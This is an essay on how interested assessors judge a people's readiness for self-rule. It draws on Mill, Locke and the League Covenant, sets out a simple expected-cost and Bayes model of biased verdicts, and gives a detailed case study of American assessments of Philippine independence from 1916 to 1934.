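# Who certifies readiness for self-rule when the assessor gains from continued control

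## Readiness for self-rule and the problem of who certifies it

A readiness condition is a rule that a people, or some other party, gets autonomy only once somebody judges it able to use that autonomy well. European empires and the United States held colonies under such rules in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and the founders of the League of Nations wrote one into a treaty in 1919. Readiness conditions also exist outside colonial government, such as when a parole board decides whether to release a prisoner. The assessor is whoever makes the judgement, and the ward is the party waiting for it. The term "ward" does not imply that the party is like a child.

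An assessor can err through premature release, which gives autonomy to a ward that cannot yet use it and may lead to civil war or a collapsed administration, or through wrongful delay, which withholds autonomy from a ward that could already use it. Even a careful assessor will sometimes make one of these errors, because a judgement of readiness is a forecast. Under colonial rule, the assessor was usually also the ruler, and revenue, military bases, careers, settlers' land or the government's reputation could depend on the verdict. Arguments about colonial rule often conflate how much such a verdict is worth as evidence with whether the ruler had any right to give it.

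### The condition in Mill and in the League Covenant

The best-known philosophical statement comes from John Stuart Mill. In *On Liberty* (1859), he defended the principle that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others, but he excepted children and what he called backward societies. He thought despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians", provided it aimed at their improvement and achieved it. The principle applied only once a people could improve through free discussion. The exception rested on a theory of history, widespread among British writers of the time, in which societies climb from savagery through barbarism to civilisation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Colonialism*, Mill believed that savages loved freedom too much to govern themselves, while serfs and slaves had learnt obedience so well that it might have stifled their capacity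 to reason.

Two years later Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government*, applied the idea to Britain's own dependencies. He judged the colonies in America and Australia "capable of, and ripe for, representative government", and thought Britain was right to let them run their internal affairs. India was, in his view, "still at a great distance from that state". He held that foreign rule there was as legitimate as any other if it did most to move the people to a higher stage, but he considered a ruling power that did not even aim at its subjects' improvement a selfish usurper. He did not say who would decide when India was ready, set a date, or describe any sign of readiness. His division also closely followed race, since the colonies he thought entitled to full self-government were those "of European race".

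After the First World War, the victors took territories from Germany and the Ottoman Empire and governed them as mandates, each ruled by one state and supervised by the League of Nations. *Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations* placed peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" under the "tutelage" of "advanced nations". It provisionally recognised some formerly Turkish communities as independent nations, which would receive administrative advice and assistance "until such time as they are able to stand alone". In Central Africa, the administering power (the state that governs a mandate or colony) ran the territory itself, subject to guarantees on matters such as religious freedom and the slave trade. Administering powers could govern South West Africa and some Pacific islands as part of their own territory.

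The drafters mentioned an end to outside administration only for the Turkish communities, and even there they named nobody to decide when it had come. They made the communities' wishes a principal consideration in choosing the administering power, but did not mention those wishes in relation to its departure. The administering power wrote annual reports for a permanent commission to examine, so the commission's main evidence came from the party with a stake in continued control. *Decolonization and Self-Determination* (Stilz, 2015) points out that the commission's members were often former colonial administrators.

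### Judging one's own cause

In *Two Treatises of Government* (1690), Locke made a classic argument for the much older opposing principle that nobody should be judge in their own cause. He imagined a state of nature, a condition without government, in which everyone may punish wrongs. He granted the objection that self-love would make people partial, since a man unjust enough to injure his brother "will scarce be so just as to condemn himself for it". But he argued that this objection also applies to absolute monarchy, which some people used it to defend. Monarchs "are but men", he wrote, and a monarch who judges his own case is worse than a private person who does so, because his subjects must submit whether reason, mistake or passion leads him.

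Locke's remedy was a common judge. In a political society, he argued, the community acts as umpire under "settled standing rules, indifferent, and the same to all parties", and anyone with a grievance can appeal to a known authority. Two parties with no such authority over them remain in the state of nature towards each other. Locke placed absolute princes and their subjects in that position, as well as independent rulers in relation to one another. An empire and a people it governs without representation fit the description fairly well.

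Mill had much the same worry, and had watched it happen. He called responsibility to the governed the greatest security for good government, but thought responsibility to anyone else was as likely to do harm as good. The British public knew little about India and cared even less. When it did interfere, it tended to act for English settlers, who had friends in Britain, spoke the voters' language and had access to the press. Mill was explaining bad government in general, but his point also applies to judging readiness for self-rule, because the settlers had a great deal to lose from a finding that Indians could govern themselves and were the ones who could make themselves heard in London.

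Mill's answer was to change who ruled. A delegated body of career officials should govern, with "as much interest as possible in good government, and as little in bad". His model was the East India Company in its last years, when it had very little power left to profit from misrule. The recommendation deserves some suspicion because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Mill worked for the Company all his life, so he was judging in his own cause. His design also deals mainly with financial interest. Mill counted it a strength that career officials "identify their character and consideration with their special trust", and for the daily work of government it may be one. But that attachment also gives them a personal interest in deciding that the territory still needs them.

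### What an interested assessor can bend

An assessor who gains from continued control can favour it at five points, and need not tell an outright lie at any of them.

The standard is the easiest to manipulate. "Able to stand alone" might mean able to keep order, balance a budget, repel an invasion or hold fair elections, and plenty of independent states would fail at least one. In National Educational Television's *Prospects of Mankind with Eleanor Roosevelt* (1960), a televised discussion of African independence, one guest said he knew of "no absolute criteria" for deciding when a people is ready. He added that one could probably make a good case that the Americans had not been ready either. If nobody fixes the criterion beforehand, the assessor can choose one that the ward fails, or raise it once the ward passes.

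Evidence can mislead even an assessor who means well. Mill observed that foreign rulers depend on local people for most of their detailed knowledge and find it hard to tell whom to trust. Since few local people seek them out except for gain, the rulers are "prone to think that the servilely submissive are the trustworthy". An official with that habit will tend to read opposition as immaturity, even though many of the people best able to run a government are likely to be in the opposition.

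Two assessors can apply the same standard to the same evidence and still reach different verdicts, because one requires near-certainty of readiness before giving up control and the other accepts a fair chance of it.

A ruler can also promise self-rule but keep control over when it comes. On 20 August 1917 Edwin Montagu, the British minister responsible for India, promised the House of Commons "the progressive realization of responsible government in India". *The Announcement of August 20th, 1917* treats this promise, more than any other single event, as the signal for the break-up of that phase of the empire. But the same statement left the British government and the government of India to judge the timing and extent of each advance. Indians had won the principle but could not make anyone act on it by a given year.

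Schooling, the last of the five, differs from the rest because the ruler controls the schools, the civil service and the budget, which largely determine whether the ward will ever meet the standard. A ruler who promotes no local official above the rank of clerk can truthfully report twenty years later that there is nobody to run the ministries, but the ruler has caused that shortage. Julius Nyerere, who led the independence movement in Tanganyika (now mainland Tanzania), made a similar complaint in the National Educational Television discussion. He reckoned that all the money the country had received in seventy-five years of German and British rule came to less than a fifth of what one development scheme, on the Rufiji, required. The figure was rough, and Nyerere was arguing a case, but if it is even nearly right, any poverty the British complained of in Tanganyika would have been partly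 the result of their own low spending.

Ritsher (1932), in *What Constitutes Readiness for Independence?*, took a harsher view. He wrote that the principal criterion of readiness in the past seemed to have been the power to cause so much violence that the ruler could not sustain its presence. Rulers almost always found the time ripe only after an insurrection or serious disorder. Mill supplies an example from the favoured group of colonies: English meddling "cost us a Canadian rebellion" before Britain stopped. Ritsher's claim is sweeping, and a successful revolt may also be evidence of a people's capacity to organise. Still, the pattern he describes is what one would expect from an assessor who gains from continued control, as a little arithmetic shows.

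### A small model of the stake

Suppose, using invented numbers, that premature release does the ward 3 units of harm and wrongful delay does 2, and let p be the chance that the ward would succeed on its own. The expected harm is 3(1 − p) from release, which does harm only if the ward fails, and 2p from continued control, which does harm only if the ward would have succeeded. For an assessor who cares only about the ward, release is better when 3(1 − p) < 2p, which means when p is above 3/5.

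Now let continued control be worth B to the assessor, in the same units. Holding on costs this assessor 2p − B, and release looks better only when

p > (3 + B)/5.

With B at 1, the threshold rises to 0.8. With B at 2, p would have to exceed 1, so the assessor never releases anybody, whatever the evidence. This happens even though the assessor gives full weight to the ward's losses and only adds its own gain to the calculation. When control is a burden, as it was for Britain in Iraq around 1930, B is negative and the assessor errs toward releasing wards too early. At B = −1 the threshold is 0.4, so the assessor will release some wards that are more likely than not to fail.

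One simple interpretation of Ritsher's pattern is that a revolt may leave p unchanged but lower B, because soldiers are expensive. The threshold then falls, and the ruler announces that the people are ready. Someone who saw only the announcements might mistake them for a record of the people's progress.

A high threshold on its own cannot distinguish a ruler who wants to stay from one who sincerely fears a collapse, because the costs of 3 and 2 are themselves a judgement. A disinterested assessor who put the cost of premature release at 8, and kept the other cost at 2, would also demand a chance of 0.8, because 8/(8 + 2) is 0.8.

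### How much to believe a verdict

Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, how much an outsider should conclude from a finding of "not ready" depends on how much more often the assessor gives that verdict to unready wards than to ready ones.

Imagined here are a hundred wards in five groups of twenty. Based on the evidence, the wards' chances of success are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, depending on the group. We assume these estimates are accurate, so the groups contain 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 ready wards. That is fifty in all, so before any verdict an outsider should give each ward an even chance of being ready. Four assessors see the same honest evidence and differ only in B. The last column shows the total harm, counting 3 for each premature release and 2 for each wrongful delay.

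| Value of control (B) | Releases when p exceeds | Truly ready among those declared "ready" | Truly ready among those declared "not ready" | Total cost to the wards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.4 | 42 of 60 (70%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 70 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 32 of 40 (80%) | 18 of 60 (30%) | 60 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 18 of 20 (90%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 70 |
| 2 | never | none declared | 50 of 100 (50%) | 100 |

At B = 1, the assessor judges 48 of the 50 unready wards "not ready", but also 32 of the 50 ready ones. Since 32 of the 80 wards with that verdict are ready, the verdict lowers the outsider's estimate of the probability that a ward is ready from 50% to 40%. At B = 2, every ward gets the same verdict, so it carries no information.

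A "ready" verdict from the same assessor is much stronger evidence. The assessor declares 18 ready wards "ready" and only 2 unready ones, so the odds that a ward declared "ready" really is ready become 9 to 1. This is a verdict against interest, meaning one that leaves the assessor worse off, and here it is right 90% of the time, compared with 80% for a "ready" from the disinterested assessor. If the assessor instead finds control a burden, "ready" is the convenient verdict and "not ready" is more informative.

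An outsider can misuse this. Discounting a ruler's "not ready" leaves the outsider with the other evidence, which may well suggest that the ward is not ready. The outsider also has to know whether the ruler gains or loses from control. Anyone who mistakes a burden for a benefit will treat "ready" as 90% evidence when it should count as 70%. And a government seldom has only one stake. The treasury may want to leave, the settlers may want to stay, and the governor may want to avoid a disaster before retirement. The table also makes the interested assessor look better by assuming that the evidence is honest. An assessor that can also shade the evidence will declare even more ready wards unready.

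In the cost column, a moderate stake raises the harm only from 60 to 70, which is bad but not ruinous. An assessor with a moderate stake also makes only two premature releases, compared with eight for the disinterested assessor. The harm becomes severe when the stake is so large that evidence no longer affects the verdict.

### Does the bias count against the condition?

One position is that an assessor's bias discredits its verdict but not the requirement that a people be ready for self-rule. Some peoples at some times might really fail at self-government, and they would be the ones harmed. If so, the problem is the assessor, and the remedy is Locke's, which is to find a judge who does not gain from the answer.

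Critics of this position correctly reply that an interested judge may still be right. In the table, 60% of the wards that the assessor with B = 1 calls unready really are unready. But half of all the wards are unready, so the assessor's verdict adds little to what an outsider could have guessed.

A stronger reply is that a disinterested assessor may know too little to judge well. Mill preferred career officials who had trained in the country and spent their lives on it to a cabinet minister who seldom stayed in office long and was thinking about English politics. An outside commissioner on a short visit may know less than either. In the model, a disinterested assessor who knew nothing about the hundred wards would put each of them at 0.5, below the threshold of 0.6, and release none. The wards would then lose 100, the same as under a self-interested assessor who never releases any.

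Courts partly solve this problem by letting the person with local knowledge testify while someone else decides. The decider must still weigh testimony from an interested expert, so the problem is reduced but not removed. And if knowledge of the place qualifies an assessor, the ruler is not obviously better qualified than the local people. Mill himself wrote that a local person of average ability knows "as it were by instinct" what foreigners learn slowly and imperfectly.

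The critics' remaining point is that nationalist leaders have stakes of their own. Mill noted that a subject people includes both oppressors and oppressed, and that the oppressors find it easier to get a hearing in London. He had in mind deposed rulers and landholders who resented any protection of the masses. Nyerere was very different from them, but he also stood to gain. The National Educational Television announcer said he would in all probability be Tanganyika's first prime minister, and Nyerere expected his movement to win all seventy-one seats at the coming election. By the reasoning in the table, a claim of readiness from a man about to take office is weak evidence because he gains if it is accepted, just as a governor gains if his claim of unreadiness is accepted.

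This seems right, and it is a good argument against letting a nationalist party certify its own country, but it doesn't make the governor a suitable judge. Locke wanted an umpire for cases like this, where two interested parties contradict each other. The party leader is somewhat more accountable, since voters can dismiss a leader who turns out to have been wrong, which the governed could not do to a colonial governor. How much that matters depends on whether the elections continue. Nyerere said there was no democracy where only assassination could remove a government, and in the same conversation he doubted that Tanganyika could have a two-party system in its first years.

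### Rule that wrongs people even when the verdict is accurate

Several philosophers hold that the ruled would still have a complaint even if the ruler found an assessor who knew everything about the territory and gained nothing from the answer.

One version of the argument is procedural. Ypi (2013), in *Qué está mal con el colonialismo*, the Spanish translation of her article "What's Wrong with Colonialism", argues that colonialism is wrong because one political collective subjects another without offering it equal and reciprocal terms of decision. Her argument doesn't depend on nationalism or territorial rights. Valentini, in *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism*, illustrates the claim with a case in which Sweden peacefully takes over Canada, governs it reasonably justly and gives everyone equal political rights. Canadians lose no civil liberties or social services, but nobody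 asked them whether they wanted the takeover. On Ypi's account, it would be wrong even if the annexed state had been unjust. It would follow that even a correct finding that a people is not ready for self-rule doesn't give another state permission to rule them.

Valentini rejects this view. If the complaint belongs to individuals, it seems to require that nobody exercise control over people without their voluntary consent. By that standard, a policeman who stops an assault would act wrongly, and so would the present government of Spain, since most Spaniards never consented to it. If the complaint belongs to the collective itself, then collectives matter morally in their own right, but Valentini thinks that only individuals do at the fundamental level. She concludes that colonialism was wrong for many reasons, but that this distinctive procedural wrong is not one of them.

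In *Why Colonialism is Wrong*, Renzo (2019) accepts part of the criticism. He first revises the procedural view to object to rule against people's will rather than rule without their consent, which distinguishes the Algerians under France from the French. He then rejects even the revised view because it cannot distinguish colonialism from forcible annexation, such as Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. He argues instead that colonialism is wrong because it damages a political community's capacity to shape its future through its own choices. He compares the community to a couple deciding how to raise their children. An outsider who forces a decision on them wrongs both, including the parent who privately wanted that outcome, because each had an interest in their deciding together. This is perhaps the clearest explanation of how a correct verdict could still wrong someone.

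Stilz reaches a similar conclusion by asking what decolonisation was for. If its purpose was only to end unjust government, a reformed empire that protected basic rights would have left its subjects with no claim to independence. She finds that hard to accept. She describes people as both "takers" of institutions, who benefit from good ones, and "makers", who have an interest in creating the institutions they live under. The right to vote covers part of that interest. The rest, in her view, is a claim to be partners in institutions they can affirm as their own.

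Weltman (2024), in *Saving cosmopolitanism from colonialism*, argues that colonialism is wrong, when it is wrong, only because of what it does to people, and that these effects are enough to condemn every colonial project in history. He accepts that rule from outside could be justified in principle, for example when foreign states intervene to stop a genocide. Of all these views, his leaves an assessor who gains from continued control with the most power to do harm, because the case for outside rule depends entirely on a forecast of its consequences, and so it matters a great deal who makes that forecast.

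Agrawal and Buchanan (2025), in *The Fundamental Wrong of Colonialism*, argue that the fundamental wrong was to regard the colonised as incapable of managing their own affairs, in effect as minors or mentally incompetent adults, and that this assumption made the other wrongs easier. A reply, *What's (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism*, argues that they merge the question of which wrong is fundamental with the question of what is wrong with colonialism as such. Ypi, Stilz and Renzo were trying to answer only the second. The distinction is fair, but Agrawal and Buchanan's proposal still implies that asking a whole people to prove its competence may already wrong them, whoever the assessor is.

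Somebody would still have to decide whether a claim to self-determination falls within certain limits. For Renzo, the claim holds "provided that the group is reasonably just". Stilz allows that there may be no duty to recognise claims that would lead to massive violations of human rights, and she expressly leaves open who should judge when a claim has been wrongly denied. The assessor would have a much smaller job, looking for gross injustice and passing a government that was merely inexperienced. But a ruler with a stake in the outcome could distort that finding too.

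### The stolen jacket

Nyerere objected to the very question of readiness in a National Educational Television discussion recorded on 6 March 1960, when Britain still governed Tanganyika under United Nations supervision. Roosevelt had asked her guests whether independence was coming too fast in Africa, and another speaker had asked why the timetable had shrunk so suddenly. If you come into my house and steal my jacket, Nyerere answered, you have "no right at all to ask me whether I was ready" for it. He might need a long time in the high courts to get the jacket back, but it was his. That December the United Nations General Assembly similarly declared that inadequate preparation should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence.

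The remark concerns the assessor's entitlement and doesn't address the ward's fitness. That makes it more radical than Locke's objection to partial judges. The court in Nyerere's story is presumably impartial, but it is asked only to decide who owns the jacket, not whether the owner will wear it well. So a neutral commission on readiness would miss his point almost as badly as a colonial governor would.

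The jacket analogy has limits. A failing state can ruin people who never asked for it, including minorities, while a badly fitting jacket troubles only its owner. It is also less clear who owns a country than who owns a jacket. Nyerere told Roosevelt that he was trying to weld about 120 indigenous tribes, along with Asians, Arabs and Europeans, into one nation, and he described such countries as artificial. A defender of the mandates might add that the law sometimes keeps property from its owner, as when a trustee looks after a child's inheritance. But a court appoints the trustee and can remove him, whereas no one appoints a thief to hold what he stole. The inheritance example also repeats the comparison with children that Agrawal and Buchanan regard as the root of the wrong.

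The remark has less force where control did not begin with a theft. A prisoner convicted by a fair court cannot use it against a parole board, and has to argue about the board's evidence and its stake in the decision. The 1960 discussion of colonies ended on more practical matters. Barbara Ward, the economist on the panel, said that people who worried about haste wondered whether the new states had the skills and equipment to govern well, and did not mean that Africans were unfit to govern themselves. Another guest thought it was better to ask how other countries could help after independence, whether or not the people had been ready for it. On that view, other countries should respond to a shortage of engineers or doctors by sending some, and the shortage does not justify continued colonial rule.

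## The Philippines, 1916–1934: one standard and opposite verdicts

The United States took the Philippine Islands from Spain in 1898 and fought until 1902 against Filipinos who had already declared their own republic. In the Jones Act of 1916, Congress gave the islands an elected two-chamber legislature and said it would recognise their independence "as soon as a stable government can be established therein", which was the only readiness condition. *The making of the modern Philippines* notes that Congress left "stable government" undefined. Congress also did not specify in that promise who would judge whether one existed. Between December 1920 and October 1921, two American administrations applied the condition to the same Philippine government and reached opposite conclusions.

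### Wilson's message

President Woodrow Wilson, a Democrat, told Congress on 7 December 1920 that the Filipinos had "succeeded in maintaining a stable government" and so had met the condition Congress had set for independence. He said it was now "our liberty and our duty to keep our promise".

Wilson relied on Francis Burton Harrison, the American governor-general in Manila since 1913. Harrison had told a congressional committee in 1919 that he took a stable government to mean one that the people elected and supported, and that could keep order and meet its international obligations. He had also handed most of the administration to Filipinos. Country Studies counts 2,623 American and 6,363 Filipino officials in 1913, against 614 Americans and 13,240 Filipinos in 1921. So when Harrison wrote in September 1921 that he was "convinced that the Filipinos are now ready", he was also judging his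 own work.

Wilson gave up nothing by announcing that the Filipinos were ready for independence, although such an announcement from a ruler seems to go against its own interest. Churchill (1981), in *The Philippine Independence Missions to the United States (1919-1934)*, points out that his party had just lost the election and that the Republicans controlled Congress. He had not recommended independence during the six of his eight years when the Democrats held both houses. She concludes that he meant to embarrass his successor. The two Filipino delegates in Washington had also lobbied his secretary to get the passage into the message. In 1919 Wilson's secretary of war, Newton Baker, had privately favoured independence in 1925, once the Filipinos had adopted a constitution that the president accepted. Wilson may well have believed what he wrote, but the same statement would have been much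 stronger evidence from a president who had to carry out the withdrawal himself.

### Four months in the islands

Warren Harding, the Republican who succeeded Wilson in March 1921, neither ignored this finding nor treated it as final. He sent Major General Leonard Wood and W. Cameron Forbes, who had been governor-general before Harrison, to investigate. Their *Report of the Special Mission to the Philippine Islands* (Wood and Forbes, 1922) includes the instructions they received from John Weeks, the new secretary of war.

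Parts of the instructions were generous. Weeks wrote that "the standard should not be one of perfection from our point of view", and he warned against comparisons with other countries and climates. He took his standard from President McKinley's orders of 1900, which called for a government designed for the happiness, peace and prosperity of the Filipinos. He said that whether the existing government had contributed to these things would depend largely on the Filipinos' own views. He then asked, sensibly, whether the courts were impartial, whether the elections were honest and whether the losers accepted the results.

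Other parts went well beyond stability. Weeks wanted to know whether the Filipinos could keep their land and resources from stronger neighbours, and what would happen to them if the United States taxed their exports as foreign goods. He wrote that a mistaken grant of independence might be impossible to correct, and that pleasing "the Filipinos of this generation" would count for little if it led to the bondage of later ones. He did not mention any harm in making a ready people wait. An assessor who weighed the risks this way would set a very high threshold even without a selfish motive.

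The mission landed in Manila on 4 May 1921 and stayed four months. Wood and Forbes alternated between about a week in the capital, where they interviewed officials, Filipinos, Americans and foreigners, and two to four weeks in the provinces. They visited 48 of the 49 provinces and held meetings in 449 cities and towns. They and their staff went into courts, schools, hospitals and jails. The reporters who travelled with them included one from an American newspaper that favoured independence and a Filipino editor who had served as an officer in the war against the United States.

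The mission's fieldwork was serious but hurried. The travelling took eleven weeks, an average of almost six towns a day if the whole party went to every meeting. The mission announced its dates well in advance, so people had time to prepare. Towns put up arches bearing the word "Welcome" and a statement that the people desired independence. Wood and Forbes noticed that the government had rushed through overdue road repairs before they arrived.

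Wood and Forbes reported that most Christian Filipinos wanted independence under American protection, that very few wanted immediate separation, and that "a very substantial element" opposed independence, especially at that time. The Moros (the Muslims of the southern islands) and the pagan peoples wanted the Americans to stay. Wood and Forbes did not base any of these findings on a count. They added that Filipinos who opposed independence were often unwilling to say so openly because they feared persecution or loss of standing. They said there was evidence that these fears were justified, but did not describe it.

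The claim was convenient because it let the mission treat silence as opposition to independence, but it had some basis. In a footnote on another subject, Wood and Forbes reproduced a clause from the franchises that the Philippine government granted to companies, which made them promise not to support propaganda against the islands' aspirations to independence. The owner of such a company had good reason to keep quiet in a public meeting. Wood and Forbes did not discuss whether the presence of an American general might also have affected what people said. A secret ballot would have addressed both fears.

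### The courts, the bank and the recommendations

The mission reported much that was favourable. Public order was excellent apart from minor disturbances in the Moro regions, and the police force of about 5,800 was "dependable and thoroughly efficient". Public school enrolment had risen by half since 1914. The legislators were representative men who conducted their business with dignity. These favourable findings are more credible than the mission's criticisms because the two men who reported them were about to recommend that the United States stay.

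Wood and Forbes found many faults, beginning with the courts. About 50,000 cases were waiting. Filipinos respected the supreme court, but the main trial courts were in a "generally deplorable" condition, and many people thought that politics and family connections decided cases. Some 350 election disputes were still unsettled, so men who had won by fraud would serve out their terms. Employers could prosecute labourers who left before their contracts ended, and in the fiscal year 1918 they brought 3,266 such cases and won 1,456 convictions. Wood and Forbes called the result "a kind of legalized peonage". They thought distrust of the courts endangered the government's stability.

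The worst finding concerned the Philippine National Bank. The legislature had founded it in 1916 and compelled every province and municipality to deposit its money there. The bank also gained control of $41.5 million that the government held in the United States to back the currency, and lent much of it to speculative businesses. It made large loans to sugar mills and coconut-oil factories at boom prices, with little security. The government's auditor put the losses at $22.5 million, in a country whose central government collected $28 million in taxes in 1920. An accountant from a New York firm wrote that the managers had run the bank "in violation of every principle which prudence, intelligence, or even honesty, dictate". At its lowest, the currency had lost almost 15 per cent of its value.

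Wilson had declared the government stable while this crisis was under way. Americans were partly responsible for it, since the bank's first two presidents were American and the second knew no more about banking than his Filipino successor. The end of the war also hurt. *The Politics and Economics of Recovery in Colonial Philippines* argues that Harrison's programme of state-led development had relied heavily on an artificial wartime prosperity, and that the return of normal trade exposed this. Even so, the government had lost most of a year's taxes through its own bank, which was a real problem regardless of who pointed it out.

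Wood and Forbes also concluded that the Filipinos were not organised, either economically or for defence, to maintain an independent state. Their own government had done much to create both weaknesses. Congress had opened the American market to Philippine goods in 1909, and by 1920 two-thirds of the islands' trade was with the United States. That year the United States imported Philippine cigars worth $10.5 million, on which the ordinary duty would have been about $30 million. The United States had also provided all of the islands' defence for 23 years, and the mission now urged Washington to begin training a local force.

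Wood and Forbes mainly recommended keeping the existing arrangement until the people had had time to "absorb and thoroughly master the powers already in their hands". Their other recommendations would have strengthened American control. They wanted the governor-general to have authority that matched his responsibilities, and they wanted Congress to annul the laws that had reduced his powers if the Philippine legislature did not repeal them. They wanted the president of the United States to settle any deadlock over appointments between the governor-general and the Philippine senate. They also said that Washington should never be left with responsibility for the islands but no authority over them.

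### What Wood and Forbes stood to gain

Forbes was comparing his successor's government with his own. He and Wood called 1913, his last year in office, "the period of greatest efficiency", and they measured the decline of the land office, the civil service and much else from about that date. If he had found that the islands were just as well governed under Harrison and the Filipinos, he would have been admitting that his own administration had not been especially valuable.

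According to Churchill, Harding had offered Wood the governor-generalship as well as the mission, and shortly before leaving the islands with Forbes, Wood announced that he would take it. In their report, signed on 8 October 1921, he and Forbes advised Congress to protect the governor-general's powers. Wood gave his inaugural address as governor-general a week later, on 15 October.

Wood seems more likely to have acted from a sincere belief that the islands needed firmer American supervision than from ambition. Onorato, a historian of Wood's years in Manila, writes that he led the mission with great reluctance. Wood had also accepted the post of provost at the University of Pennsylvania and expected to take it up after a short term as governor-general. But a sincere belief can bias a judgement as much as a salary can, and outsiders find it harder to detect.

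Wood and Forbes also seem to have made up their minds early. *The Philippines* (1921), in the New Zealand Times of 27 July, carried a Reuters telegram from Manila about a preliminary report to Harding. The telegram's sender expected the report to recommend keeping the islands, supervising them more closely and clearing out the courts, which is close to what the mission advised in October. Wood and Forbes still had more than a month of work ahead. They had already seen a good deal, so this does not prove prejudice, though Churchill thinks their findings probably differed little from the opinions they had brought with them.

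A private letter from Forbes to Weeks in August weakens the report's case more. Forbes wrote that they had worded the report gently, partly because there were "instances of the same sort of graft and incompetence" in American government, mostly in cities and towns. Nobody concluded from corruption in American cities that the United States lacked a stable government, so if the faults in the Philippines were of the same sort, they could not by themselves show that the Philippines lacked one.

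Several points count in the mission's favor. The bank's losses were real, and the figures came from the government's own auditor. Wood and Forbes put the ultimate responsibility for bad appointments on the American governor-general, although it suited Forbes to blame Harrison. They wrote that the failures did not prove any "essential incapacity" in Filipinos. Churchill reports that two leading Filipino politicians, Sergio Osmeña and Rafael Palma, privately admitted that the conclusions were generally fair, if sometimes too severe. The sources she cites there include a cable from Wood himself, which weakens her evidence somewhat.

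### The Filipino answer

Jaime de Veyra, one of the Philippines' two delegates to the U.S. House of Representatives, replied in the Congressional Record. *The Filipinos' Answer to the Wood-Forbes Report* (de Veyra, 1922) includes a letter to Harding, a speech by Osmeña, and a long analysis by Maximo Kalaw, a dean at the University of the Philippines.

Kalaw's main charge was that the Americans had changed the test. Harding had sent the mission to check Wilson's statement, so it needed to use Wilson's standard, a stable government. That standard dated back to McKinley's promise to recognise Cuba once it had a government able to keep order and observe its international obligations. McKinley's secretary of war, Elihu Root, later added free elections and constitutional limits on power. The League of Nations also required stable government of new members, and it had admitted Austria, Bulgaria,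 Costa Rica and Finland. Weeks had replaced this standard with McKinley's orders of 1900, which covered how Americans should govern the islands, not when they should leave. According to a report that Kalaw quoted, Wood went further and told a meeting that a stable government meant, among other things, civic courage, adequate hospitals all over the islands, a common language and the ability to defend the country. Kalaw answered that even France had been unable to repel Germany alone.

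He was right about the substitution. Wood and Forbes never discussed the promise in the Jones Act in their own text. Judged by the Cuban test on the facts they collected, the Philippine government passes on order, elections and constitutional limits but does less well on international obligations. The National Bank had asked its creditors in Shanghai for more time to pay, and Kalaw conceded that in finance Filipinos had "made the greatest blunders", though he argued that other countries had needed moratoriums too. Because he advocated independence, his public admission is good evidence that the mission had its facts about the bank right. The dispute was mainly over how those facts bore on the condition.

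Kalaw also attacked the comparison with 1913. He argued that an appointed government is often more efficient than an elected one because it has no voters to please, so a loss of efficiency after the change does not show that the people cannot govern themselves. He quoted Harrison's claim that the government had spent over 7 million pesos more than its income in 1913, though Harrison was not a neutral witness on Forbes. De Veyra and his fellow delegate made a similar point about the courts, noting that a few of the hundred or more federal district courts in the United States had 63,844 cases pending between them. The figure is weaker evidence than they hoped because the United States had a much larger population, but it does show that a stable state can have a large backlog of cases.

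Kalaw replied that the people would never "thoroughly master" their powers, because no democracy had done so. He wished the mission had made "even an approximate guess" at how many years that would take.

The Filipino leaders had their own stake in the question, since they would govern an independent country and had to win elections in the meantime. The Philippine legislature sent delegations to Washington almost every year from 1919 to 1933 to ask for independence. In June 1922 Osmeña and Manuel Quezon, the president of the Philippine senate, led one that asked Harding for "immediate, complete, and absolute" independence. In private, as Churchill shows from American records, they told the War Department's chief official for the islands that they would accept Filipino control of local affairs under American control of foreign relations, and that they preferred no date for independence to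 a distant one. That official may have heard what he wanted to hear, but three months earlier both men had helped American businessmen in Manila draft a similar plan. Their public petitions are therefore weak evidence that they wanted immediate separation or thought the country was prepared for it. Kalaw's argument about the standard does not depend on their sincerity.

Harding told the 1922 delegation that "the time is not yet for independence". He praised the islands' progress but did not say what was missing or when he expected it. Weeks had already admitted that a referendum would very probably favour independence, but said this would not prove that independence was good for the islands. Kalaw had proposed a plebiscite as the best way to learn what people wanted, and in 1926 the Philippine legislature passed a bill to hold one. Wood vetoed the bill, blocking a direct test of his and Forbes's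 claims of hidden opposition to independence.

### A second opinion in 1926

By then Wood and the legislature were in open conflict, and President Calvin Coolidge sent Carmi Thompson, an Ohio politician with interests in iron ore and coal, to make a new assessment. After almost three months in the islands, Thompson too advised against independence for "a long time to come" and added that the United States "must be the final judge" of when the Filipinos could stand alone.

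About half of the six reasons Thompson gave, as Churchill lists them, concern the Filipinos' ability to govern. He said they lacked the money for an independent government, a common language, and newspapers with enough readers to form public opinion. He also predicted economic disaster if free trade with the United States ended. The other two reasons were that American business needed the islands as a base for its growing trade with Asia, and that leaving might complicate international relations there. Neither concerned whether the Philippines had a stable government, but Thompson stated his country's interest openly, so readers could take it into account.

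Thompson was also interested in rubber. A companion on the voyage out recorded him as saying that it was one of his main concerns, though he was not advertising it. *Philippine comment in American Press*, a collection of newspaper opinion from the time, includes the statement that the American government wanted rubber grown in the southern islands and that the dominant Filipino politicians stood in the way of large American investment. Thompson later recommended that the United States keep the southern islands of Mindanao and Sulu and replace Filipino officials in Mindanao with Americans and Moros. The Moros' dislike of rule by Christian Filipinos gave him a separate reason to recommend this, so we cannot tell how much rubber influenced him.

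Thompson was harder on his own side than Wood and Forbes had been. He was Wood's friend, and Coolidge had publicly supported Wood, yet Thompson blamed the deadlock partly on Wood's reliance on army officers as advisers. He also wanted to give Filipinos more control of internal affairs as their capacity grew. These conclusions went against that side's interest, and they annoyed Wood and the War Department. Coolidge made no new recommendations as a result.

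### When control became a burden

In March 1934, Congress passed the Tydings–McDuffie Act, which promised the islands independence after a transition of about ten years. Churchill attributes the act to the Filipino missions, to a persistent anti-colonial conscience in the United States, and to agitation by American farm and labour groups during the Great Depression. The missions had been coming since 1919, and American anti-imperialists had opposed the annexation from the beginning, but the pressure from farmers and unions was much newer. The Democrats, who had long been friendlier to independence, had also taken control of Congress, so economic interest was not the only thing that had changed.

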